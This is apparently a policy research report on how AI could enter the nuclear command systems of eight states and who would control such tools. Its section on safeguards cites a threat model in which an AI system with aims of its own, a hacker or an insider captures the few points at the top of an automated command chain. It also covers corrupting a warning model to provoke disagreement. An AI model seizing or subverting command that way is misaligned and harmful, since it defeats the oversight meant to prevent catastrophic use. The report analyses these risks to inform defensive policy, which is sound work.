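
Perimeter is a Russian backup command system for retaliating after an attack has destroyed the leadership and normal communications. According to the Russian defence ministry's website, it entered service in 1986, and Karakaev confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it was still on duty. Western media call it the Dead Hand and often describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. Ryabikhin warns that its characteristics are officially unknown and that much of what circulates about it is rumour.

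Lewis and Tertrais give the most careful account, drawing on a reference work by the Russian specialist Valery Yarynich and a history by the journalist David Hoffman. Combined with Ryabikhin, it gives the following sequence:

1. The Kremlin or the General Staff activates the system, without which nothing else can happen.
2. The system looks for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a short historical essay and a weaker source, says that the sensors measure ground tremors, light and air pressure.
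3. The system establishes whether it has lost all contact with the political and military authorities.
4. If the explosions are confirmed and contact is gone, officers on duty in a protected bunker can give the order to retaliate. Beudot puts their number at three.
5. Special command missiles take off and, during their flight, transmit launch orders to the surviving land-based and submarine missiles.

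On this account, people must activate the system beforehand and give the order at the end, but they may have nothing to do at the missile sites. Ryabikhin writes that Russia can launch even if the personnel of the missile units are dead. In that case, the usual two-person rule would not apply at the silo, and the officers in the bunker would be the last human check.

Lewis and Tertrais explain that Soviet planners conceived of a fully automatic version of the Dead Hand in the 1980s but never put it into service. RAND, the American research organisation, blurs the difference between that version and the real one when it describes the Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". The part about national leaders is consistent with the documented account, since by then they are dead or unreachable, but "without oversight"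 is harder to reconcile with officers who must still give the order.

Claims that Perimeter uses AI are weaker still. Ryabikhin repeats, as unconfirmed information, that AI software forms its core. Perimeter entered service in 1986, so if the claim has any basis, it most likely refers to fixed rules for combining sensor readings. In November 2018 the Russian news agency Interfax published a report with a headline saying that Perimeter had been modernised, based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates the report. An upgrade could have added new communications, sensors or software, but no reliable public information shows which.

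Perimeter shows how little a human in the loop may be able to do. The officers would be cut off from their superiors and would know about the explosions mainly from the machine. If engineers replaced the rules in the second step with a trained model, the formal safeguards would remain and the officers would still have to give the order, but they would have no good way to tell a nuclear attack from a fault in the model.

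### China

The Chinese Communist Party controls the armed forces through the Central Military Commission. Formally, the party and the state each have a commission, but the two usually have the same members. China's top leader normally chairs both and is also the party's general secretary and the country's president. Cunningham (2019) writes in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* that the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest political body, must both authorise any alert or use of nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais point out that Xi Jinping chairs both the commission and the Standing Committee, and was the only civilian on the commission chosen in 2017. They conclude that he would probably decide alone and might consult the Standing Committee only as a formality.

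The commission also runs the command system more directly than its counterparts elsewhere. Since 1967 it has commanded the missile forces itself, while the other services receive their orders through regional commands. An order probably goes from the commission's joint operations centre to Rocket Force headquarters, then through missile bases and brigades to the launch companies. The leadership has consistently put strict control ahead of the survival of its weapons. Cunningham reported that in 2019 China still kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, in a central depot inside a mountain. This made an unauthorised launch very difficult but left the force less able to survive a first strike.

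Despite this caution, the missile force automated its communications. It decided to develop an automated command system after 1973, and a research institute within the force solved the early problems, including unreliable computers and the difficulty of typing Chinese characters. The system reached all units in about 1998. Commanders in Beijing can use it to watch launch preparations on live video and to send orders straight to lower units, a practice called skip-echelon command. Chinese leaders thus accepted automation that let them see more and depend less on intermediate officers. The history also shows how closed the process can be, because the missile force helped design the system it needed and then used it. Technology companies may now play a larger part through military-civil fusion, a policy that Saltini describes as merging civilian innovation with military development.

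China's need for fast warning may be growing. Cunningham estimated in 2019 that China was probably a decade away from being able to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. By 2025, according to Su and colleagues, analysts believed that China was fielding an increasingly capable network of warning radars and satellites, and the United States had said that China might be moving towards such a posture. Su and colleagues add that nobody has directly tied AI to these efforts. If China did adopt launch on warning, its leaders would have to decide within minutes based on sensor data, which would make an AI classifier much more attractive.

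China has moved from official silence on AI in nuclear weapons to a narrow commitment. In 2023 Saltini found that officials stressed the human role in weapon systems generally but had not said whether humans would stay in the loop for nuclear decisions. Academics and some officers agreed informally that AI should not replace people. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani, writing in October 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, stress that this commitment does not cover the use of AI elsewhere in the command system. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 did not mention military AI.

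Su and colleagues explain that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, whereas the American term also covers sensors. Any future Chinese pledge about AI in NC3 might therefore be even narrower, leaving out the warning radars.

No outside body in China is known to have the power to inspect the command system. Scholars do discuss the risks in public. Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt its output in an emergency. The scientists and engineers who build the weapons have argued for restraint in the past, but RSIS questions how much influence they still have now that power is so concentrated around Xi.

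### Britain and France

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, although the prime minister may secretly appoint up to three ministers as deputies. Two senior Cabinet Office officials, one military and one civilian, help authenticate the order. It then goes to a naval operations room at Northwood, outside London, and on to a submarine, with two people checking it at each stage. One historian has suggested that the chief of the defence staff must also agree, but Lewis and Tertrais report that former officials vigorously dispute this.

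British submarines do not depend on the electronic locks found on most American weapons. The Ministry of Defence, which buys and runs the system, has argued that such locks are not relevant because so many people must act together to launch. Software that made some of those people unnecessary would undermine that argument.

Each British prime minister writes four letters of last resort, one for each submarine commander, to be used if the government is destroyed. In the past, the options have included retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an allied command. The letters address the same problem as Russia's Perimeter system but leave the final assessment to a naval officer.

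British ministers have promised to keep political control of nuclear weapons in human hands, but have said little about AI in the systems that support decisions to use them. Asked in the House of Lords about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence replied in February 2025 that research was under way to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in sensitive applications. Su and colleagues cite this answer as evidence that the government recognises the risks. The answer neither confirms nor rules out that Britain uses AI in nuclear command today. Parliament is the clearest outside check in any of the eight states. A special Lords committee on AI in weapon systems reported in December 2023 that AI could threaten the ability to retaliate and make an adversary more likely to strike first in a crisis. The committee could question ministers and publish its findings, but the ministry's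 2025 answer shows that parliamentary questions may reveal little.

The French president may order nuclear use without formally having to consult anyone. The head of the president's personal military staff reportedly authenticates the order with a separate code, and the chief of the defence staff ensures that the forces carry it out. The order would travel over a dedicated network. A reserve network for emergencies uses antennas hung from balloons that are carried on vehicles. The defence ministry's procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, buys most French military equipment, including communications equipment.

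France verifies nuclear orders more formally than the other seven countries. One chain of people implements the order, while a separate security chain confirms that it came from a legitimate authority and that the forces are doing exactly what the president ordered. The security chain usually includes a special unit of the gendarmerie. An inspector of nuclear weapons, who reports directly to the president, checks that the procedures work. This separation could also protect against a faulty AI tool if the two chains did not use the same one. Sharing a model would create the same problem as merging satellite and radar data.

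French officials see uses for AI in intelligence, cyber defence and the evaluation of military options, but in 2023 Saltini found almost no official discussion of AI in nuclear forces. This was partly because the French considered the technology immature, and partly because French debate about deterrence is traditionally conservative, so raising the subject could itself look like a departure from established policy. French experts worried more about other states relying too much on AI. In January 2025 the defence ministry's ethics committee issued an opinion on military AI in general, which recommended clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions an AI system performs. Parliament votes on the defence budget, but the inspector, the gendarmes and the committee all answer to the executive.

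### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's Nuclear Command Authority, in its present form since 2003, has two councils. The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use, and under a 2017 military doctrine the ultimate decision rests solely with the prime minister. The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser and including the service chiefs, provides the information for that decision. An AI tool for assessing an attack or comparing options would therefore most naturally enter through the Executive Council. The Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons, while the Cabinet Committee on Security has reviewed the command structure, targeting strategy and alert procedures. Su and colleagues found that official documents largely avoid the subject of AI in nuclear systems, although retired officers discuss it openly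 and call for human oversight. Parliament has no seat of its own on either council and no known procedure for examining such software.

In Pakistan the National Command Authority decides on nuclear policy and use. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include senior ministers and the heads of the armed forces. A general leads its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which handles planning, security and much of the development of the nuclear forces, including their command system. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army further by letting its chief recommend who commands the nuclear forces. In 2024 Pakistan endorsed an international blueprint that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions, but it is under strong pressure to speed up its warning. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear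 command centres. An adviser to the Pakistani prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Su and colleagues see this as a significant incentive to use more AI. Pakistan has proposed national oversight and investigation mechanisms for autonomous weapons, but its own nuclear command has no known comparable outside check.

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it has published no nuclear command procedure and has no official position on using AI in one. Lewis and Tertrais infer that the prime minister must involve at least one other authority, probably the defence minister, but they cannot tell whether this means consent or only authentication. It is also unclear what happens when one person holds both offices, as has often happened. The defence establishment presumably buys and runs the system. Israel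 could hardly promise human control over nuclear weapons without admitting that it has them, so nothing about its use of AI can be inferred from its silence. This secrecy also prevents public scrutiny by the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces puts them under the sole command of Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, assisted by a command body whose members he appoints. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" could mean by machine, but it could equally mean by officers following standing orders, and the law does not mention AI. It also does not specify who determines that the command system is in danger. The condition is much looser than Perimeter's because it requires neither a nuclear explosion nor a complete loss of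 contact with the leadership, so a false warning could be enough to meet it. The clause may be intended mainly to deter attempts to kill Kim, in which case the government benefits from keeping it vague. The state and the military buy and run the system, and no independent body can check them.

### How political systems affect adoption

Secrecy is a better guide to how visible AI adoption will be than to how fast it will happen. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division or China's Rocket Force could probably introduce a classifier without anybody abroad noticing for years. A closed military organisation has no parliament that can delay the money and no auditor who can ask for test results, but it can still adopt technology slowly. China's automated command system took about 25 years to reach every unit, despite the secrecy and the top leadership's direct interest, because political turmoil and poor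 computers held it back.

A second expectation, that leaders who distrust their subordinates will also distrust machines, seems only partly right. Such leaders seem to resist a machine that could act without them but welcome one that helps them watch or bypass the people below. The Soviet Union kept strict control over its weapons, and Perimeter was the only known exception to its refusal to delegate a launch in advance. China accepted a more vulnerable force to keep its warheads locked away. Yet both countries automated a great deal. Russia's newer command network, planned for introduction after 2016, can also send combat orders directly to missile launchers. This pattern is an inference from a few cases, but if it holds, it creates a risk, because the intermediate officers whom a suspicious leader would like to bypass are also the people who might question a mistaken order.

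This preference will be harder to maintain with China's missile submarines. A missile unit on land that loses contact can still receive orders by messenger, but a submarine cannot. A submarine must also carry its warheads to be able to fire them, so they cannot stay locked in a mountain. Cunningham expects Chinese leaders may have to consider giving commanders some authority in advance. They might instead spend heavily on communications, including AI that finds a working route for a message, to preserve central control.

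A state's public declarations also don't show how much restraint it exercises in using AI. Britain and France have said more than Russia about ethics and human control, but neither has published a list of the AI systems in its nuclear command. Russia has made no clear commitment, yet the head of its missile forces has publicly explained why AI is not ready to replace people. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2025), a journal article about Russia, warns that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently and that AI could make them more likely to misread one another. For instance, Russia may regard an automated backup as a guarantee of retaliation, while the United States may see it as a machine that could start a war by accident.

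Nuclear posture may matter as much as the political system. Britain always keeps at least one armed submarine at sea. Because that submarine should survive a first strike, the prime minister has less reason to act on an early warning, and AI is most useful for keeping communication links open. A neighbour's missiles would reach Pakistan within minutes, so it would be under pressure to speed up its warning even if its parliament oversaw every contract. Saltini similarly expected a state with a no-first-use policy to focus its use of AI on early warning, rapid response and accurate retaliation. A change of posture could therefore alter a country's interest in AI while its institutions stayed the same. This matters most for China, where a move to launch on warning would give leaders who have always insisted on strict control a reason to depend on AI assessments.

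## Civilian control and military interests in the choice of technology

In most nuclear-armed states one political leader may order nuclear use, but the armed forces hold the weapons, run the warning centres and write the strike options. The technology that connects the leader to the forces can shift power between them. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe a trilemma in which nuclear weapons must meet the always/never requirement and also stay under much stricter civilian control than ordinary arms. Measures that serve one aim often harm another. For example, a lock that needs a code from the capital strengthens civilian control but leaves the weapon useless if an attack has destroyed the capital.

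### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between assertive and delegative control of nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilians control the means of using the weapons, for instance by holding the codes or having a separate organisation guard the warheads. Under delegative control, commanders hold everything they need to fire, and civilians trust them to wait for an order. In a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), Feaver describes China's practice of separating the weapons' custodians from their operators as relatively assertive.

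A leader can also delegate the authority itself. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised the American armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The main benefit of pre-delegation was that an enemy could not disarm the country by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. It was also far cheaper than building communications that could survive any attack, and the president could take the authority back once contact was restored.

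A commander who may have to act alone must be able to give an order that everyone below will accept as genuine. This creates a risk, because the commander could also make an unauthorised order look genuine. A coded lock would prevent the commander from acting alone unless the commander also had the code.

Feaver and Geers add that civilians have to understand the rules they have signed, because their understanding and the officers' diverge over time. Also in 1957, General Curtis LeMay of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. In October 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the standing instructions, which called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president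 was dead or missing. The advisers wanted to allow a response against only one of the two countries, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack, options the existing instructions apparently lacked.

The two categories overlap in practice. Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* that every state gives lower commanders the ability to use its weapons at some point, perhaps only late in a crisis, and may do so earlier for some weapons than for others. The American record fits this argument. Tertrais writes that until the early 1990s the commanders of American missile submarines could technically launch without any outside input, although army and air force weapons in Europe had carried locks for decades.

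### How organisations treat safety rules

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, treats the same system as a set of organisations. He argues that military organisations care about their budgets, autonomy and reputation as well as safety, and that they follow routines few people re-examine. After a failure, the people who know most about it often have reasons to keep quiet or to blame one individual, so the organisation learns less than it should. Sagan also draws on the theory of normal accidents, which holds that small errors in a complex system will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Backup devices can make this more likely because they add complexity.

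Feaver gives an example from the break-up of the Soviet Union. An order to swear loyalty to Russia, meant only for Russian officers, reached Ukrainian officers by mistake. Ukraine's leaders reacted by blocking the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons and trying to gain access to the launch controls of strategic missiles.

More optimistic scholars expect governments to recognise that nuclear weapons are special, build careful procedures and copy good practice from others. They also expect many famous close calls to look less close on inspection. None of the four political crises in the 2013 volume, in Russia, France, China and Pakistan, ended in a nuclear catastrophe. Sagan's reply, as Feaver relates it, is that a passenger who survives a flight on which the wing cracked and the engines failed will be glad to be alive but will not praise the aeroplane. Feaver thought the Soviet case fitted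 the pessimists' view much better, but he admitted that it could not settle the debate.

Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, connects the two theories. He argues that people matter most, followed by the rules for using devices, and then the devices themselves. Past reviews of American nuclear command found faulty equipment, but more often found that officers had invented work-arounds for cumbersome procedures without their superiors knowing. Feaver describes this as the paradox of control, in which tighter restrictions by superiors risk leaving subordinates unable to do their jobs and give them a stronger incentive to get around the restrictions.

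### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is the coded lock that most American nuclear weapons now carry. Its history is a good test of both theories because the pressure for the locks came mainly from civilians, the military had reasons to object, and declassified documents cover much of the dispute.

The pressure began in Congress, whose Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected American nuclear weapons held with NATO forces in Europe in 1960. Tertrais writes that the committee found protection against theft or unauthorised use amounted to one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. It recommended electronic locks, which two scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, had studied for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and considered the weapons safe enough given what the forces had to be ready to do. According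 to slides by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), the "P" in the locks' acronym first stood for "prohibited", and officials chose "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive.

President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had more leverage than the committee. They stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. They also had to deal with reassuring reviews, such as the Partridge Task Force's, which found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), an archive briefing reposted by OpEdNews, reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy the task force had not focused on the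 security of the weapons.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choice in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, published with the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four possible aims in order of technical difficulty:

1. stopping a single mentally disturbed person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
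4. making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive for the first aim and would deter the third. The fourth needed a weapon that destroyed itself if somebody tampered with the lock. Wiesner priced five programmes. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert. The most expensive, at $23.4 million, covered all nuclear weapons committed to NATO, including those for American carrier aircraft in European waters, with installation complete by August 1964. Kennedy chose the most expensive on 6 June, eight days after the memorandum.

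Wiesner gave assurance that the lock need not reduce readiness. Any echelon of command could hold the code, including the American officer who had custody of the weapon in the field, and if that officer held it, the weapon would be as ready as before. The lock therefore did not create assertive control by itself. Control was assertive if Washington held the code and delegative if the custodian did, although an inspector would have seen the same lock in both cases.

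Adoption was slow and uneven, even though the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO programme top priority that March. According to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the European installation was finished in September 1962. That date is hard to believe, since the priority order came six months later. The same article says that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found in 1974 that some tactical weapons still had no PALs, and that the work was finished about two years later. Tertrais writes that in the early 1980s around half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks.

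Kennedy's order did not cover the Air Force's Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on them until a feasibility report was ready. Until 1977, according to the former launch officer Bruce Blair, Minuteman crews could launch without a code from outside. The Navy's submarine crews could do so until the early 1990s. After the committee's inspection in 1960, outside control by code therefore took about 16 years to reach tactical weapons, 17 to reach Minuteman and more than 30 to reach submarines. Each service could give a real operational reason for the delay. A submarine, for example, may lose contact with its headquarters just when it needs the code.

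### The dispute over eight zeros

In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on Minuteman missiles. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential (Blair 2004). According to Blair, the missiles had a code, but for years it was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

The Air Force denied this to the House Armed Services Committee (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) answered with documents. The Minuteman technical manual of June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheel switches and instructs crews to keep them at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist tells a crew member to turn a switch that enables the missile, with no step for entering another number first. The manual of March 1978 includes that step. SAC's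 official history for 1977 explains that the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch control centre, and that in future the code would arrive with the launch order.

Some of the disagreement is about wording. The Air Force wrote that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Nobody has ever launched one in war, so the sentence could be literally true even if eight zeros was the setting that would have worked. Bellovin made a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), that Blair had confused PALs with other systems for controlling use. A PAL does differ from the Minuteman code, because it locks the warhead, while the code made the missile ready to accept a launch command. But this difference does not affect the main question of whether the crew needed something from outside to fire.

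Blair's case that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) could launch independently is strong. He advocated nuclear disarmament and relied partly on memory, but SAC had no motive to invent an "independent launch capability" in its own classified history. The evidence on why the code was zeros is weaker. Blair's explanation, as doc.surf reports it, is that SAC feared the real codes would not be available when needed. Kennedy's 1962 order covered only NATO weapons, so the Air Force did not disobey him.

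The reason for the 1977 change fits Sagan's theory better than any account in which civilians discover a danger and fix it. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer missile crews. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty, which weakened the two-person rule. Requiring a code from outside compensated for the weaker rule. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years and the Air Force had ignored it. The stronger lock arrived once it helped SAC reduce the number of crews. Until then, a former defence secretary could believe that the problem had been solved in the 1960s.

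### Influence without formal delegation

Launch codes control who can fire nuclear weapons, but AI in early warning and planning affects what the person with authority believes, and can do so without any document transferring power. Military planners had a similar influence before AI. General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, said that official policy required the country to be able to absorb a first strike before responding, but that planners built a process that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Blair (2014) quotes Butler to explain why a president would have needed more will to hold back than to attack. No president had delegated the decision, but the planners had settled much of it by choosing the targets, the timing and the options.

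With the example classifier, the most obvious way to gain such influence is to set the score at which officers examine a track. A less obvious way is to choose the training data. Suppose that developers train the classifier on equal numbers of real missiles and harmless objects, and that it gives a new track a score of 0.9. On the training data, that score means odds of nine to one that the track is a missile. But if only one track in 10,000 at the warning centre is a real missile, the correct odds are nine times 1/9,999, or about 0.0009, which is a chance of less than one in a thousand. The two results differ only because they assume different proportions of real missiles.

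Competent engineers would correct for this, but they would have to enter a figure for how often real missiles occur, and no neutral figure exists for a nuclear attack. The right figure depends on whether there is a crisis, what the adversary wants and whether its leaders are rational. A president would expect to make these political judgments. If a contractor or a warning officer enters a high figure during a tense month, the president sees a more alarming score but not the figure that raised it.

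The design of the president's display matters in the same way. Its designers choose which option comes first, whether "wait" appears as an option, how large the countdown is and whether the screen shows how uncertain the warning is. These choices would matter most when few people are advising the president. In an article for the Arms Control Association, Blair described emergency conferences over foreign missile launches in which none of the advisers joined in time, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM, who briefs the options. If STRATCOM had also designed the display, the president would then have no source of information independent of STRATCOM.

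This can happen even if officers do not want more power. An engineer may put the most-used option at the top because that is good design, and a warning centre may prefer a low threshold because it would be blamed for a missed attack. Sagan's argument about routines and interests covers both cases. It also suggests that the organisation running the classifier will be slow to disclose the classifier's mistakes, especially if it has already told Congress that the system works.

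### How the same tool can help or weaken civilians

*Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that presidential authority seems to secure civilian control, but that this control is precarious because presidents may make concessions to military expertise. AI could reduce the need for such concessions. The defence secretary's staff could run its own model on the raw sensor data, or use one to check how much a strike plan depends on a doubtful assumption about the enemy's air defences. A civilian adviser who could ask a model for twenty variations of an option in an afternoon would rely less on the three that the planners preferred.

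But an AI tool can also leave a leader unable to question its advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that runs from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation to the leader. The leader is formally in the loop but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation. According to the article, an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken NORAD's 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to check information from outside that data to discover the error.

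Whether AI strengthens civilian control depends less on the model than on who has access to other evidence. White House officials can question a classifier's score if they also receive the raw tracks, the main reason for doubt and the telephone number of a radar site, but not if they receive the score alone, however accurate the classifier is on average. A second model for civilians would help little if it used the same merged data or came from the same program office.

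A president with a good independent model might still defer to the military. *Principals with Agency* (2022) studied disagreements between civilians and the military over special operations, cyber operations and nuclear strategy. It found that civilians deferred when the military had a near monopoly on information, but also in cases where military expertise faced competition. This finding weakens the case for AI as a remedy but does not eliminate it, because a civilian who wants to disagree still needs grounds. Exercises would probably help, because a president who has seen the two models give conflicting answers in an exercise would know what to ask if it happened in a real crisis.

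### Which safeguards leaders accept

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, offers a theory of which controls governments will adopt. Soldiers normally obey, but in narrow circumstances they may question an order, delay it or refuse it as plainly unlawful. If autonomous systems replace them, a bad order meets no such resistance. A hacker, a plotter inside the government or an AI system with aims of its own would then need to capture only the few points at the top. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

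- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Codes and protected communications serve this purpose.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids a weakness that all parts share.
- Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring a second person's agreement at the top or by leaving people below free to refuse an illegal order.

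Torges argues that commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, because they protect commanders' control against outsiders and faulty machines. Soundness often meets resistance because it constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it.

The PAL story supports this claim only if we specify whose control a safeguard protects. PALs protect the integrity of command, so by Torges's reasoning they should have been easy to adopt. Kennedy adopted them within days, but some services took decades. There are several commanders, and a lock that protects the president's control takes ability away from a missile crew or a submarine captain. A president's approval therefore does not ensure that a safeguard is adopted if the people who lose control are also the ones who must install it.

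The evidence on soundness is thinner but mostly agrees with Torges. In his 2017 testimony, Feaver mentioned proposals to require other cabinet officials to certify some launch orders, or to require consultation with Congress in some scenarios, but an American president still needs nobody's consent to order a launch. China formally requires two bodies to agree, but Xi Jinping leads both. Russia may be the exception, if Ryabikhin is right that a launch needs codes from at least two of the three briefcases. However, Tertrais wrote in 2013 that most informed sources thought any one of the three was enough.

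For AI, the theory predicts that leaders will readily pay to protect a launch classifier from hackers and to keep one faulty model from misleading every command post. An independent model that tests military advice would strengthen the president but open the military to scrutiny, so a president might order one and then wait years for a version that works. Leaders would be least likely to adopt a tool that alerts other officials when a president's order conflicts with the evidence.

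The argument against extra checks is serious, and more than an excuse for keeping power. If an adversary believes that such checks could stop or delay a legitimate order, it may hope to win by striking first. Feaver warned the Senate that features that make a system "fail impotent" could undermine deterrence, and that a reform that lengthened decision time could still make nuclear war more likely if it left the arsenal unusable in a crisis. The Joint Chiefs' complaint about PALs was an early version of this argument. Wiesner conceded part of it, acknowledging that a locked weapon would not work if the number needed to unlock it failed to arrive.

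The strength of the argument depends on the case. Requiring a second signature could do serious harm if missiles were due in ten minutes and the second official was on an aeroplane. It would do much less harm if a president were considering nuclear first use after weeks of conventional war, when an hour's delay would rarely change the outcome. It would also do less harm in a country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack. Feaver preferred reforms that give the president more time and bring more advisers into the discussion, such as better communications. AI that analyses warnings faster could do the same, provided that the minutes saved go to the discussion and planners do not use them to demand a faster launch.

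A check on the warning need not take long either. Two independent models could run side by side and add no delay while they agreed. If they disagreed, an extra few minutes might prevent a war. But an enemy who could corrupt one of the models might cause a disagreement on purpose, just before a real attack. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the models disagree, and if civilians do not, the programmers will have to. A rule to wait favours "never", while a rule to trust the more alarming model favours "always".

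## Which uses to adopt first, and when

A government can decide on each use of AI in nuclear command separately. For example, it can let software predict when a radar part will fail and still refuse to let software advise the president. It can sensibly decide which uses to adopt first by considering what an error could cause and whether somebody could catch it before it did any harm.

### Ranking uses by the cost of an error

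*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, gives the most detailed public criteria. According to Lin, a use is less risky if mistakes do little harm, if companies are already pursuing something similar, and if people have time to review the output and can check it against a known truth. It is also less risky if the rest of the system still works without the AI, and if an independent safeguard can limit the worst outcome. These six conditions concern different things and can't be added into a single score, so Lin suggests asking how many of them a proposed use meets. The table uses them to order five groups of uses.

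| Use | What an error could cause | Who could catch it, and how fast | When to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and network defence | A missed fault, or a healthy link cut off | Technicians, in hours or days | Now, if a person approves any disconnection |
| Planning in peacetime | A flawed option that stays in the war plan for years | Planners and civilian reviewers, in weeks or months | Early, for calculations that reviewers can repeat |
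| Warning and attack assessment | A false alarm or a missed attack | Warning officers, in minutes | Later, and at first only as an addition to existing checks |
| Recommendations to the leader | A strike ordered for a bad reason | The leader and a few advisers, in minutes | Last, if at all |
| Execution | A launch nobody ordered, or an order that never arrives | Possibly nobody | Message routing with a fallback; never the launch itself |

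Predictive maintenance meets all six conditions. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for its Minuteman III maintenance data, which is scattered across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A wrong prediction causes an unnecessary inspection or misses a worn part that a technician may still find. Lin would also use AI to help vet people with access to nuclear weapons, by flagging worrying information for a human reviewer. Network defence belongs in the same group only if the software does no more than raise alerts. If it can disconnect a suspicious part of the network by itself, a false alarm at the wrong moment could block a launch order, which is an error of execution.

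Planning has higher stakes but leaves time for review. If a program proposes a flight path for a cruise missile, a second team can recalculate it. The same program is more dangerous in a crisis, when it re-ranks options every few minutes and nobody has time to repeat the work. It should then be classed with programs that make recommendations to the leader.

The example classifier, which scores possible missile launches, meets perhaps three of Lin's conditions. Missile tests and space launches provide some known answers to check it against, officers can work without the score if they keep the sensor data, and a second kind of sensor limits the damage from a false alarm. But the stakes are very high and the officers have only minutes. A recommendation to the president fits the conditions less well, because nobody can establish afterwards whether an option the president rejected would have been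 better. It also raises a question of accountability, because Congress has no say over a model comparable to its say over a president's senior advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop that February, points out that Congress often confirms or promotes those advisers.

Execution covers both routing messages and launching missiles. A routing tool can fail without disaster if the network then falls back on fixed routes and the receiving crew confirms that the order arrived. But if a tool launches a ballistic missile by mistake, nobody can correct the error, because the missile can't be recalled.

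### Who would choose a different order

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop, about 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks, rated early warning as a low-stakes use and planning as a riskier one. They reasoned that an AI planner needs a great deal of data about both sides' capabilities, geography and possible threats, and that the risk is lower only if this data is based on established facts rather than theory or biased information. This is a strong objection to software that predicts how an enemy will behave, which should be adopted much later than software that calculates routes.

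Their low risk ranking for early warning is less persuasive for a trained classifier, because they were thinking mainly of rule-based programs that combine data streams. They became more worried when the discussion turned to generative AI. They also concluded that AI is riskiest where stakes are high, real data is scarce and human oversight is difficult. All three conditions would apply to a classifier facing the first large missile attack in history.

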